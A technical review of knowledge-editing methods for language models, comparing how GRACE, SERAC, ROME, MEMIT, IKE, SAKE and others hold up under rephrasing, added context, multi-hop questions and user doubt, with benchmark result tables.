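A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would fire when the question appears alone but not when it follows the passage. Real encoders don't weight every token equally, so the drop could be smaller or larger.

Fill-in-the-blank questions cause a different problem for GRACE if its keys come from the last token of the prompt. In "Tim Cook, who works for", the state at "for" prepares the model to name a company. If the blank comes earlier in the sentence, the last token may be a full stop, whose state may be far from the stored key even though the question is the same. SERAC's classifier depends more on its training pairs, which for zsRE were questions instead of sentences with gaps.

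### Loose gates and strict gates

Lowering a threshold or widening a radius catches more rewordings but also more unrelated questions. Wrongly applying an edit is harmful in SERAC because the counterfactual model, which then answers the question, is much smaller than the original and has learned only to answer questions about edits. When Mitchell and colleagues gave this model out-of-scope questions, it answered 12.3% of the easy ones and 4.2% of the hard ones correctly. SERAC still did little damage overall because its classifier rejected 99.6% of the easy questions and 96.7% of the hard ones. On a fact-checking task, however, the classifier let through 29.4% of the hard out-of-scope claims.

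Hartvigsen and colleagues tested the trade-off by making 3,000 edits to a small T5 model with different starting radii. With larger radii, the edits applied to more unseen rephrasings but interfered more with the model's other answers. The choice of layer also mattered, and edits at one late layer did not generalise at all with a small radius. The 3,000 edits included several rephrasings of the same questions, so GRACE could widen its radii in a way that isn't possible when an editor is given only one wording of each fact.

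He et al. gave each method one wording per fact. The table shows their results, in percent, after they made all the edits in sequence, using a set of false facts about popular subjects from Wikidata. The last column shows accuracy on unrelated questions, which is only about 30% even for the unedited models.

| Model | Method | Direct prompt | Reworded prompt | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
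| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Unedited | 0.2 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| | GRACE | 48.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 |
| | SCR | 76.6 | 73.5 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unedited | 0.2 | 0.4 | 30.2 |
| | GRACE | 40.9 | 0.4 | 28.5 |
| | SCR | 88.2 | 87.0 | 28.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Unedited | 0.4 | 0.4 | 31.9 |
| | GRACE | 52.8 | 0.2 | 31.7 |
| | SCR | 85.1 | 76.0 | 22.2 |

GRACE's gate is so strict that its edits almost never carry over to reworded prompts. SCR handles most rewordings, but on Llama-2 it loses more than half of the correct answers to unrelated questions, compared with fewer than 2 points on Llama-3.1. SCR relies on the edited model to reject irrelevant facts, so its gate is probably more accurate when the model is better at this.

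The trade-off also depends on how well the gate represents meaning. On Llama-2, GRACE missed the rewordings and still lost 5 points on unrelated questions, which suggests that some unrelated prompts lay closer to its keys than the rewordings did, a problem that no choice of radius can fix. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced SERAC's lower-compute classifier with the one that reads both texts together, success on the harder zsRE questions rose from 92.1% to 98.3%, and the share of unrelated answers that changed fell from 2.9% to 0.9%.

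### Newer gates

Several recent methods replace the fixed threshold. *MedREK* (2025), a method for medical models, learns a prototype vector and retrieves an edit only if its key is more similar to the question than the prototype is, so the threshold varies with the question. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025) retrieves a large set of candidates and filters them with a strict relevance classifier. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) treats relevance as an entailment test, with the stored fact as the premise and the question as the hypothesis. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) uses a small network to switch the edit on or off based on the model's hidden state.

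A second check does not always help. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, built INLAY, an editor that stores each answer as a sequence of tokens and raises those tokens' scores when its gate fires. On false edits from MQuAKE, gating lowered accuracy by up to 15.9 points. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because the verifier also gave the wrong edits confidence scores above 0.97. Singh then trained a classifier on how far the best candidate stood out from the others, which recovered 15.9 points in two of the test conditions.

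But a fixed rule that never ignored the edits did just as well. Singh ran all three of INLAY's options on 1,689 questions: outputting the stored answer, reasoning from the retrieved text, and ignoring the edits. Choosing the best option for each question gave 78.7% accuracy, the same as the fixed rule. The trained classifier had helped only by overriding a gate that rejected too much. All of these questions asked for the new answer, so none required ignoring the edits. When Singh removed the relevant edit from the store for half the questions, choosing the best option for each question was 4.2 points more accurate than the fixed rule.

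A gate can lose points on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts by firing too often, because those prompts are out of scope. INLAY itself scored 82.3% on them with Qwen2.5-7B. Singh's conclusion that current benchmarks cannot measure a gate's decision at all is therefore too strong, but the finding does show that a test of edit success alone favours the loosest gate. Singh also reports bugs in the preprint's routing code but says they did not change the main results beyond noise.

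### Questions that need two facts

One search is often not enough when an answer depends on several facts. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, one edit makes James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E, and another moves the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model is then asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. This question mentions neither Watt nor the university, so searching with it is unlikely to find the second edit.

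Weight editors do badly on multi-hop questions. After MEMIT edited GPT-J, the model recalled 96.2% of the edited facts but correctly answered only 7.0% of multi-hop questions. Before editing, it correctly answered 40.5% of multi-hop questions about the original facts. This scoring is generous because it counts a case as correct if the model correctly answers any one of three wordings. *PokeMQA* (2023), which also splits questions into parts, introduced a stricter score that requires every intermediate answer to be right.

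Splitting the question makes each query to the gate simpler, but it also gives the gate more chances to fail. If each lookup leads to the right answer 93% of the time and the errors are independent, the editor correctly answers 86% of questions that need two edits and 75% of those that need four.

Most questions also mix edited facts with unedited ones. In Singh's sample from MQuAKE, 277 of 354 groups of questions had only one edited fact in a chain of two or three. Singh's first version of INLAY stopped whenever it found no edit for a step, and scored 5.0%, compared with 22.5% for answering in one go. Letting the model answer those steps from its own knowledge raised the score to 47.5%.

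The same fallback can return the old answer when the retriever misses an existing edit. *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) therefore uses a staged search. It first tries the candidates above a similarity threshold. If there are none, a language model chooses the most plausible candidate. If that fails, a separate detector checks whether the question concerns a relation that an edit has changed.

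How well the model splits the question matters as much as the search. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) tested MeLLo and PokeMQA on questions that can have several correct answers or require finding what two lists have in common, such as the places where two films were both shot. The table gives accuracy in percent with 1 edit and with 3,000.

| Model | MeLLo, 1 edit | MeLLo, 3,000 edits | PokeMQA, 1 edit | PokeMQA, 3,000 edits |
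|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6 | 10.8 | 13.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 11.6 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.1 | 35.6 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.6 | 20.5 | 39.5 | 31.7 |

The abstract of *COMPKE* attributes the 39.5% to MeLLo, but its results table lists it under PokeMQA. The smallest model often couldn't follow the instructions for splitting a question. With its original prompt, MeLLo also left out steps such as finding the overlap between two lists, because none of the prompt's examples showed such a step. A larger store of edits lowers accuracy, probably because more edits resemble each question, but the decline is less steep than MEMIT's drop from 28.6% to 2.0% on Qwen2.5-7B.

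### After the gate finds the right edit

SCR and MeLLo leave the retrieved fact in the prompt as text, so, as with IKE, the model can answer without using it or stop using it after an objection. When Mitchell and colleagues kept SERAC's classifier but replaced its counterfactual model with the original T5-large, which received the edit in its prompt, success on zsRE fell from 98.6% to 48.7%. T5-large had been fine-tuned to answer questions without supporting text, which may be why it often failed to use the edit. Newer chat models use such text much more readily, and with SCR they answered 81% to 88% of direct zsRE questions correctly.

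The model's ability to disregard a pasted fact can also help by correcting some of the gate's mistakes. The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether the expected consequences of an edit follow and whether related facts stay the same. In Singh's comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, pasting retrieved facts into the prompt scored 43.8%, compared with 28.7% for INLAY and 14.5% for ROME. INLAY forces the stored answer whenever its gate fires, so it fails if the question is about the edited person but a different relation.

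Editors that substitute a hidden state fail in other ways. GRACE's value is the same whatever the prompt says, so an objection can't weaken it as it would weaken a sentence in the prompt. But an objection changes the hidden state that GRACE compares with its keys, and if that state moves outside the radius, GRACE doesn't apply the edit and the original model answers. Even asking the question in a different form can have this effect, and Singh recorded no successes for GRACE on 147 CounterFact edits to GPT-J.

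The new answer can also fail to appear when the gate should fire. A direct prompt reproduces the stored key, yet in He and colleagues' tests GRACE answered only 49% to 61% of direct zsRE questions correctly. Replacing one state probably gives too little control over an answer generated over many tokens. The problem was worse on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. After 100 edits to that model, GRACE succeeded on 38% of direct questions, compared with 90% for SCR. He and colleagues found that edited reasoning models sometimes produce the new answer and then reject it. Asked about a character's father, one model began with the new answer, "Dagobert", then wrote "Wait, no" and gave Clovis I as its final answer.

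A fixed value also can't adapt to the question. If "Does Tim Cook work for Apple?" falls within the radius, the value still pushes the model towards "Amazon" when the right answer is "no". Hartvigsen and colleagues similarly acknowledge that changing the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID would not update its answer about the second-to-last one.

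## The families compared under rephrasing, added context and doubt

Most of the tests described so far cover one or two families of methods. Ma and colleagues tested methods from every family with the same kinds of edits, prompts and scoring rules, so the methods' scores can be compared directly. They first released the study in February 2024 as *Is it Possible to Edit Large Language Models Robustly?* and changed the title later that year. Most of its results come from the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat.

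### The same prompts for every method

The researchers took 2,000 test items each from CounterFact and zsRE and made one edit at a time. They tested each edit with 16 kinds of prompt. Three of these add no context: the direct prompt, the dataset's own paraphrase (the "equivalent prompt"), and a cloze, which is a longer sentence with a blank for the answer.

Another twelve combine four kinds of preceding text with three forms of question. The preceding text is one of the following:

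- about 300 words on the subject from Wikipedia
- the same passage with a Wikipedia text about something else in front of it
- an invented conversation about the subject, three to five turns long
- the same conversation with an unrelated exchange inserted, such as a hotel booking

The question that follows is the direct prompt, a cloze, or the direct prompt with a pronoun in place of the subject's name. A final kind of test uses two conflicting prompts to raise doubts about the new answer.

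An edit succeeds if the new answer appears in the first sentence of the model's output. This is stricter than checking which answer the model assigns a higher probability. Accuracy and reversion can overlap because one output can contain both the new answer and the original one. On CounterFact's cloze prompts, IKE had 97.8% accuracy and 16.8% reversion, so at least 14.6% of its outputs contained both. None of the tests measures locality.

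The table shows accuracy on CounterFact with Llama-2-7B-chat, in percent. The last row gives reversion.

| Prompt | MEND | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 55.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Equivalent prompt | 9.6 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Cloze | 2.5 | 66.7 | 73.4 | 1.4 | 97.8 |
| Related context | 13.7 | 55.7 | 81.2 | 70.9 | 93.2 |
| Related context, pronoun | 10.7 | 21.3 | 39.6 | 5.3 | 83.5 |
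| Doubt | 9.8 | 16.9 | 24.2 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Doubt, reversion | 30.6 | 40.7 | 33.9 | 40.8 | 49.3 |

### Where each method loses the new answer

MEMIT did slightly better after 300 words of related text (81.2%) than on the equivalent prompts (78.2%). The related text ends with the direct prompt verbatim, so the edited layers still process the subject's name in familiar wording. When a pronoun replaced the name, MEMIT's accuracy fell by half. That fits the way closed-form editors attach a fact to the subject's name, since a pronoun gives the edited layers a different key. MEMIT's rate of reverting to the old answer rose from 2.0% on equivalent prompts to 14.5% after related text and 27.3% when that text led up to a pronoun.

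SERAC almost matches IKE on equivalent prompts but fails on clozes. Ma and colleagues blame its scope classifier and suggest that SERAC could match IKE if the classifier were perfect. Their figures support this explanation for pronouns but less clearly for clozes. They also tested KN, a method that alters individual neurons, and it succeeded on only 2.3% of direct prompts, so a model edited with KN is a rough stand-in for an unedited one. After related text and a pronoun, SERAC's reversion rate was 43.4% and KN's was 43.3%, as we would expect if SERAC's classifier left these prompts to the original model. But on clozes without context, SERAC reverted in 28.6% of cases and KN in 47.2%. The classifier probably did send many of these clozes to SERAC's counterfactual model, which has only 160 million parameters and failed to fill the blank.

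IKE leads in every row of the table except doubt and the direct prompt, where four methods score almost 100%. Its accuracy on clozes was 75% to 79% after three of the four kinds of context and 98.3% after the fourth, related Wikipedia text. The higher score is odd because the same text lowered IKE's accuracy on the direct prompt.

An appendix adds results for fine-tuning, which trained a single layer for 25 steps on each of 1,000 CounterFact edits. The FT-M variant scored 100.0% on direct prompts, 70.5% on equivalent prompts and 90.6% after related text. When a pronoun followed, it scored 85.7%, slightly above IKE's 83.5%. Under doubt, FT-M fell to 7.1%, and the FT-L variant scored 12.8%.

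FT-M's resistance to added context may come partly from applying the edit too widely. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to almost any question, and Ma and colleagues report no locality score that would rule this out for FT-M. The 7.1% does show that the FT-M model doesn't give the new answer to every prompt.

### What the doubt test measures

Both doubt prompts begin with the new answer ("Tim Cook works for Amazon" in the running example), as if the model had just given it. The milder prompt then rejects that answer without giving another. The second gives Apple as the correct answer, adds a concession and apology in the model's voice, and stops just before the corrected answer.

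The second prompt already includes the model's concession, so "Apple" is the natural continuation even for a model that would have kept to "Amazon" if it had written its own reply. IKE's 1.3% is therefore weak evidence of how often an in-context edit would fail when a user merely objects.

Two later studies score the prompts separately, both using GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) tested 150 CounterFact edits, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) tested 120. The table gives the accuracy that Cao and colleagues report, in percent.

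| Method | GPT-2 XL, doubt only | GPT-2 XL, old answer and concession | Llama-2-7B, doubt only | Llama-2-7B, old answer and concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 17 | 3 | 1 | 66 |
| ROME | 36 | 7 | 3 | 41 |
| MEMIT | 25 | 3 | 12 | 54 |
| IKE | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

IKE fails on both prompts, so the scripted concession can't be the only cause. Scialanga and colleagues got similar results with the one-sentence edit that begins "Imagine that", which scored 4.0% and 3.3% on GPT-2 XL, and 0.0% and 4.0% on Llama-2-7B.

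But the doubt-only prompt also has problems. A model that follows it has to abandon the new answer, and Scialanga and colleagues add that its repetitive wording often leads models to repeat the input. On Llama-2-7B, it barely separates the four methods, which all score 12% or less.

The gap between weight edits and IKE on Llama-2-7B therefore comes almost entirely from the prompt with the concession. An edit succeeds on that prompt only if the model names Amazon immediately after text admitting that Amazon was wrong. A weight edit that passes this test is persistent, but the model is also ignoring the conversation. In a product where users can't write the model's turns, this situation would arise only if the model had already conceded by itself.

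Some of the accuracy under doubt may also come from the prompt rather than the weights. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned Llama model gave the new answer for 45% of direct prompts but 66% of prompts with the concession. The new answer appears at the start of those prompts, so the model may have copied it.

Under doubt, the model edited with KN gave the new answer 0.8% of the time and reverted to the old answer 49.1% of the time, almost the same as IKE's 1.3% and 49.3%. With these prompts, IKE has about as much effect as an edit that hardly worked to begin with. No reversion rate under doubt exceeds 49.3% on either dataset or either size of Llama-2. This fits the earlier guess that nearly all returns to the old answer come from the prompt that states that answer. The later studies report only accuracy, so they can't confirm this.

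### Results that complicate the ranking

IKE is less robust on zsRE. Its accuracy dropped to 33.0% when the prompt contained an unrelated passage, then the Wikipedia text, then a cloze. It was still the best of the four methods tested, ahead of MEMIT at 20.3%, ROME at 12.5% and SERAC at 2.5%.

Added context also reduced the accuracy of weight edits more on zsRE than on CounterFact. Putting related text before the direct prompt lowered ROME's accuracy from 95.9% to 20.9% and MEMIT's from 92.5% to 40.3%. ROME's reversion rate was 19.7%, so most of its failures gave neither the edited answer nor the original one.

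Doubt did less damage to weight edits on zsRE, where ROME scored 40.1% and MEMIT 47.3%, compared with 7.4% for IKE. One reason may be that the unedited model already assigned the new answer at least as much probability as the old one for more than a third of zsRE items, compared with about 15% of CounterFact items.

On CounterFact, accuracy under doubt was higher on the larger Llama-2 model. ROME's accuracy rose from 16.9% on the 7B model to 44.8% on the 13B model, and MEMIT's rose from 24.2% to 58.7%. Reversion also rose slightly, from 40.7% to 42.9% for ROME and from 33.9% to 39.1% for MEMIT. The accuracy gains came mainly from fewer responses that gave neither the new answer nor the original one, so the 13B model may simply have been better at answering awkward prompts. MEMIT was weaker on the 13B model in easier tests, scoring 85.8% on direct prompts and 60.7% on equivalent ones. Ma and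 colleagues did not test IKE or SERAC on this model.

In-context editing is also weak under doubt when the edits are true. In another test, Ma and colleagues edited GPT-J with facts that had really changed between April 2021 and April 2023. IKE's score fell from 85.4% on equivalent prompts to 2.1% under doubt, while ROME's fell from 73.9% to 46.3% and MEMIT's from 73.9% to 42.7%.

IKE doesn't always handle new wordings best, either. Cao and colleagues found that it scored higher than ROME on paraphrases with Llama-2-7B (89% against 81%) but lower with GPT-2 XL (70% against 80%). IKE also preserved only 34% of unrelated facts on Llama-2-7B and 17% on GPT-2 XL, while ROME preserved 91% and 86%.

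A larger reversal appeared when Cao and colleagues edited facts about well-known subjects and then asked about those subjects by another name. IKE succeeded on 5% of these questions with Llama-2-7B and 1% with GPT-2 XL, compared with 73% and 53% for ROME. This conflicts with the 88.8% that Hsueh and colleagues reported for IKE on subject synonyms. One possible explanation is that IKE's retain demonstrations, which show the model ignoring a new fact when the question is about a different subject, also lead it to treat an unfamiliar alias as a different subject.

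### Conversations that never argue

An edit can also fail in an ordinary conversation, without a blunt prompt expressing doubt. Ma and colleagues found this when they had GPT-4 chat with MEMIT-edited models for up to five turns about each of 50 edits, drawn from MQuAKE's false facts. They instructed GPT-4 to confirm the edit, ask about closely related matters without revealing the old or new answer, and then return to the edited fact. People read the transcripts and judged the results.

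In one case, the edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession, the model correctly gave it as biologist, but its answers about who wrote the book then became confused. The model returned to the old answer in 38% of the conversations, although the user never insisted on it. However, GPT-4's final question could present both answers as alternatives, which may have prompted the model to give the old one.

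The edited model also made obviously false statements in 78% of the conversations. In 16% it claimed that a real subject, such as the actress Ellie Kemper, was fictional. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model invents such details to support its confusion or to avoid answering. They don't report how often the unedited model made false statements in comparable conversations, so it is unclear how many of the false statements the edits caused. They also didn't run the conversations with IKE, so their results don't show whether an in-context edit would have lasted longer.

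### Facts about well-known subjects

Ma and colleagues found that edits to popular facts hold up worse under rephrasing. They grouped CounterFact edits by each of three measures of popularity: the subject's monthly Wikipedia views, its number of links in Wikidata, and the number of two-step paths in Wikidata between the subject and the object.

Success on direct prompts stayed high in every group, but success on paraphrases fell clearly as popularity increased. ROME dropped to about 14, 21 and 9 points below its average on the three measures, respectively, and MEMIT to about 11, 13 and 7 points below. The drop matters outside the benchmarks because most subjects in CounterFact and zsRE get hundreds of views a month, while many in ordinary question-answering datasets get tens of thousands.

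Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, found the opposite. They took medical facts from a clinical database and measured each fact's popularity by the number of research papers mentioning both its subject and object. ROME's success on paraphrases was 68.4% for facts found in fewer than 10 papers and 72.5% for facts found in at least 1,000. MEMIT, MEND, IKE and fine-tuning also did better on paraphrases of the popular facts, by 2.6 to 5.1 percentage points. For most of the methods, success on direct prompts changed little with popularity.

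The two findings are compatible because the edits differ. CounterFact replaces a true answer with a false one, so for popular facts, training has strongly supported the *old* answer. Yi and colleagues added true facts, so popularity means that training has already supported the *new* answer. In both cases, the edited model handles rewording better when its earlier training favours the edit. Yi and colleagues instead attribute their result to rare medical facts more often having several correct answers, as when one disease is associated with many others.

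IKE doesn't lead on paraphrases in their results either. It scored 43.7% to 48.8% across the popularity groups, while ROME scored 68.4% to 72.5%.

### Repairs to ROME

Ma and colleagues tried three ways of making ROME more robust, using 1,000 CounterFact items. The first changes the edit by adding related passages, unrelated passages and conversations of up to 100 tokens to the short random prefixes over which ROME normally averages its key. The other two change only how questions are handled. In one, a model first identifies the fact being requested, and the edited model then uses that statement to help it answer. The other prompts the edited model to rewrite a question if it refers to the subject by a pronoun.

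The table gives accuracy in percent. The researchers tried the split twice, once with the edited model identifying the fact and once with GLM-4, a separate model.

| Prompt | ROME | Longer prefixes | Split, edited model | Split, GLM-4 | Pronoun rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 67.0 | 70.6 | 41.7 | 70.4 | 66.7 |
| Related context | 55.6 | 71.8 | 62.1 | 74.0 | 62.6 |
| Related context, pronoun | 21.0 | 29.0 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 36.8 |
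| Doubt | 16.9 | 13.5 | 75.5 | 51.3 | 16.9 |

Longer prefixes make edits more robust to added context because the key then reflects more of the text that might come before a subject's name. They don't help with doubt, where the problem is a claim in the prompt about the answer.

Splitting the question turns a difficult prompt back into something close to the direct prompt, which ROME handles almost perfectly. This raises accuracy under doubt from 16.9% to 75.5%, but the instructions for identifying the fact show the model how to remove the same objection that the test uses. One of their three solved examples has the wording of the doubt-only test prompt, and its solution is the direct prompt without the objection. The model might do worse with an objection worded differently, and it might also discard a justified correction.

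The split also lowers accuracy on clozes by about 25 points. Ma and colleagues suspect that the edit damaged the model's reasoning. Giving the first step to GLM-4 brings accuracy on clozes back to 70.4% and gives the best average across the tests. But accuracy under doubt is then lower than when the edited model does both steps, and Ma and colleagues don't explain why.

### SAKE: changing the state after the model has read the objection

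Scialanga and colleagues designed SAKE to keep its edits in place under doubt. It modifies the hidden state in the model's last layer, just before the model turns that state into a prediction, and leaves the weights and prompt unchanged.

SAKE prepares an edit from CounterFact by having a language model write 100 paraphrases of the direct prompt. It runs the model being edited on each paraphrase and records the last-layer state at the final token. These *source* states lead to the old answer. It then runs the paraphrases again, each preceded by the new answer and an instruction not to mention the old one, and records the *target* states, which lead to the new answer. SAKE uses an in-context edit during preparation, but the finished edit doesn't need the new fact in the prompt.

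Next, SAKE computes a map from source states to target states. If the source states have mean μₛ and covariance Σₛ, and the target states have mean μₜ and covariance Σₜ, the map is

$$m(h) = Ah + b, \qquad b = \mu_t - A\mu_s$$

$$A = R^{-1}\,(R\,\Sigma_t R)^{1/2}\,R^{-1}, \qquad R = \Sigma_s^{1/2}$$

This map solves the optimal transport problem, that of moving one distribution onto another at the least total cost, when both distributions are normal. With one-dimensional states, *A* is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. Suppose the source states have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the target states have mean 10 and standard deviation 3. A state of 2.5 is half a standard deviation above the source mean, so the map sends it to 11.5, half a standard deviation above the target mean. Adding only the difference between the means would give 10.5, which ignores the change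 in spread.

SAKE converts each incoming prompt to a vector, and a scope gate applies the map only if that vector lies within a set distance of the centre of the paraphrases.

SAKE scored 98.7% on both doubt prompts with GPT-2 XL, and 92.0% and 98.7% with Llama-2-7B. ROME's highest score in the same tests was 33.3%. On CounterFact paraphrases, SAKE scored 84.9% with GPT-2 XL and 82.0% with Llama-2-7B, compared with 73.7% and 68.2% for ROME.

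The choice of map explains little of this resistance to doubt. Scialanga and colleagues also tested an adapted version of ActAdd, which adds a fixed vector to a hidden state and, in these experiments, used SAKE's gate. ActAdd handled only 30% and 34% of paraphrases, yet it scored between 81% and 98% under doubt. Both methods intervene on the model's states while it is answering. SAKE does this after the last layer has processed the whole prompt, so no later layer can restore the old answer in response to an objection. An objection could still defeat the edit by moving the prompt outside the gate's threshold, but the doubt prompts are unlikely to do so because they repeat the direct prompt almost exactly.

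An edit of this kind is hard to dislodge, whether or not the challenge to it is justified. If a user brings evidence that Tim Cook has since left Amazon, the gate may still open and the map will still push the model towards the old edit. SAKE also changes answers that it should leave alone. On RippleEdits questions about the edited subject but a different relation, the answer stayed the same in only 58% of cases on GPT-2 XL and 57% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 39% and 30% for ROME.

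Cao and colleagues reproduced SAKE's resistance to doubt, with scores from 92% to 99%. But on well-known subjects, SAKE succeeded on only 45% of direct prompts with GPT-2 XL and 47% with Llama-2-7B, while ROME succeeded on 96% and 99%. Their method, MEGA, makes a similar change across many middle and late layers, where they had found that attention contributes most to the new answer. It scored 97% to 100% under doubt and 80% to 82% on direct prompts about well-known subjects. But when the question concerned another relation, MEGA left the answer unchanged only about a third of the time. Cao and colleagues report results for the best range of layers for each model and dataset, so some of MEGA's advantage may come from that selection.

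### Weight edits on newer models

Both reruns of the doubt prompts use models from 2023 or earlier. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence for newer models, with tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5. It did not include an in-context editor, so its results show only how weight edits hold up.

Xie and colleagues placed one of three texts before the direct prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question containing it, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" after an edit that makes Donald Trump president. None of these texts contains a statement that the new answer is wrong. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact items on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer. The locality figures come from the items with Wikipedia summaries.

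| Method | Locality | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 52.4 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 47.6 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 85.1 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 86.1 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 89.0 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which the added text had brought back the old answer, so these figures don't estimate how often edits fail in general. AlphaEdit, a newer closed-form method, has the best locality of the five methods in the table but the highest reversion rates after summaries and repetition, so newer closed-form methods are not necessarily safer. Fine-tuning and MEND revert less but change far more unrelated answers. A plausible reason is that context can more easily override an edit that disturbs the model less.

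To find out how the old answer returns, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model with and without the added text, then copied hidden states from the run with the text into the run without it, one layer at a time. Copying the state at the subject's last token had its main effect in the earlier layers, where it weakened the new answer but did not put the old one ahead. Copying the state at the end of the prompt had a larger effect in the later layers and did put the old answer ahead. They traced this to particular attention heads, which carry information about the old answer to the end of the prompt.

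## The families compared under denial, argument and opposing documents

The doubt prompts of Ma and colleagues challenge an edit once, and one of the prompts includes a scripted concession by the model. Users can also repeat an objection, give reasons for it or paste in an article. Two studies tested longer challenges, and in both, a fact stated in the prompt held up badly. Closed-form edits withstood ten rounds of denial on two of three models in one study but did poorly on every test in the other.

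### Correcting errors that a model really makes

Older editing datasets contain many questions that a model can already answer correctly without editing. Huang and colleagues found that the unedited Llama-2-7B correctly answered about 47% of the questions in a dataset of recent Wikidata facts, 37% in zsRE and 61% in WikiBio.

HalluEditBench is a stricter benchmark built from 143,557 Wikidata triples in nine domains, including geography, health and business. Triples with more than one right answer were removed, the rest were turned into questions, and only the questions that a model got wrong were kept. This left between 12,619 and 14,366 errors for each of three chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The benchmark uses about 2,000 of these errors per model, or over 6,000 in total. Because each model got all of its questions wrong, it scores zero on the direct prompts before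 editing. For example, Llama-3-8B gave "Pierreport Hill" as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago, and the edit changes this to El Cerro del Aripo.

They compared seven editors: ROME, MEMIT, GRACE, three kinds of fine-tuning (FT-L, FT-M and LoRA) and stating the fact in the prompt without demonstrations. They call the last one ICE, but it is unrelated to Qi and colleagues' distillation method of the same name.

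On HalluEditBench, GRACE generally corrected the most errors on direct prompts, followed by stating the fact in the prompt, then LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, FT-M and FT-L. Some methods did much worse on it than on older datasets. For example, FT-M scored almost 100% on three older datasets with Llama-2-7B, but it corrected only about 60% of the errors in HalluEditBench on Llama-2 and Mistral.

### The same fact in other forms of question

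GPT-4o rewrote each question in five ways: as a paraphrase, a multiple-choice question, a yes-or-no question naming the right answer, a yes-or-no question naming the model's original error, and a reversed question, such as "Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point?"

The unedited models answered some of these questions correctly, so a model can miss a fact in one form of question and recall it in another. Putting the fact in the prompt was the only method that clearly improved on this baseline. The other methods raised scores slightly or lowered them, and GRACE lowered them on every form of question.

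GRACE's score must have dropped because the stored state changed previously correct answers, such as "Yes", "C" or the name of a country. If the gate had failed to fire, the original model would have answered and the score would have stayed the same. The gate may have fired too often because of the chat format, in which every prompt ends with the same tokens marking the start of the model's turn. GRACE compares states at the last token, and these may have been similar across prompts. This explanation is a guess, and Huang and colleagues didn't test it.

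The locality questions ask for a different fact about the same subject, such as the capital of Trinidad and Tobago. On Llama-3 and Mistral, every method except FT-M and the prompted fact left fewer than 40% of these answers unchanged. FT-M preserved about 80% on Mistral, and the prompted fact preserved about 60% on Llama-3. GRACE had the worst locality of the seven methods on Llama-2 but the third best on Mistral.

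Every method did worse on questions that take two to six steps to answer, such as which mountain range contains the country's highest point. Putting the fact in the prompt worked slightly better than leaving the models unedited, while most other methods did worse than no edit. Because these edits correct errors, an unedited model can already give the correct range, the Northern Range, even though it cannot name the peak. Huang and colleagues suggest that models memorise such answers instead of working them out.

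### Ten rounds of denial

Huang and colleagues tested robustness by first asking the direct question and then denying the answer up to ten times. They began each denial with "Your answer to the original question is wrong," then asked whether El Cerro del Aripo is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago and told the model to reply "Yes" or "No". The score is the share of "Yes" replies in each round.

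On Llama-2-7B, every method's score fell sharply over the rounds. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral, the scores for ROME and MEMIT stayed fairly high and almost constant. The prompted fact and GRACE did poorly, even though they corrected the most errors on the direct prompts. LoRA also did poorly, so storing a fact in the weights doesn't guarantee it will withstand denial.

These scores are hard to interpret because the denial names the new answer but never the old one, and its meaning depends on what the model said before. If the model had answered "El Cerro del Aripo", a "Yes" shows that it stuck to the edit. If the edit had failed and the model had answered "Pierreport Hill", the denial is correct, and a model that picks up the new answer from it could sensibly reply "Yes".

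A model that answered "Yes" to every question would get a perfect score. Suppose model A answers "Yes" to 80% of the questions, but would also answer "Yes" to 75% of them if they named a wrong answer. Model B answers "Yes" to 60%, and would do so for only 10% if they named a wrong answer. HalluEditBench would rank A higher, although B is much better at distinguishing the right answer from a wrong one. Huang and colleagues describe no check for a bias toward "Yes".

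GRACE and the prompted fact leave the original weights in place, and both score low, so the unedited models don't seem to tend to say "Yes" after a denial. ROME and MEMIT must have changed this on Llama-3 and Mistral, probably by storing the fact, but they could also have made the models more likely to agree with any suggestion. Asking the same question about a wrong answer would distinguish these explanations.

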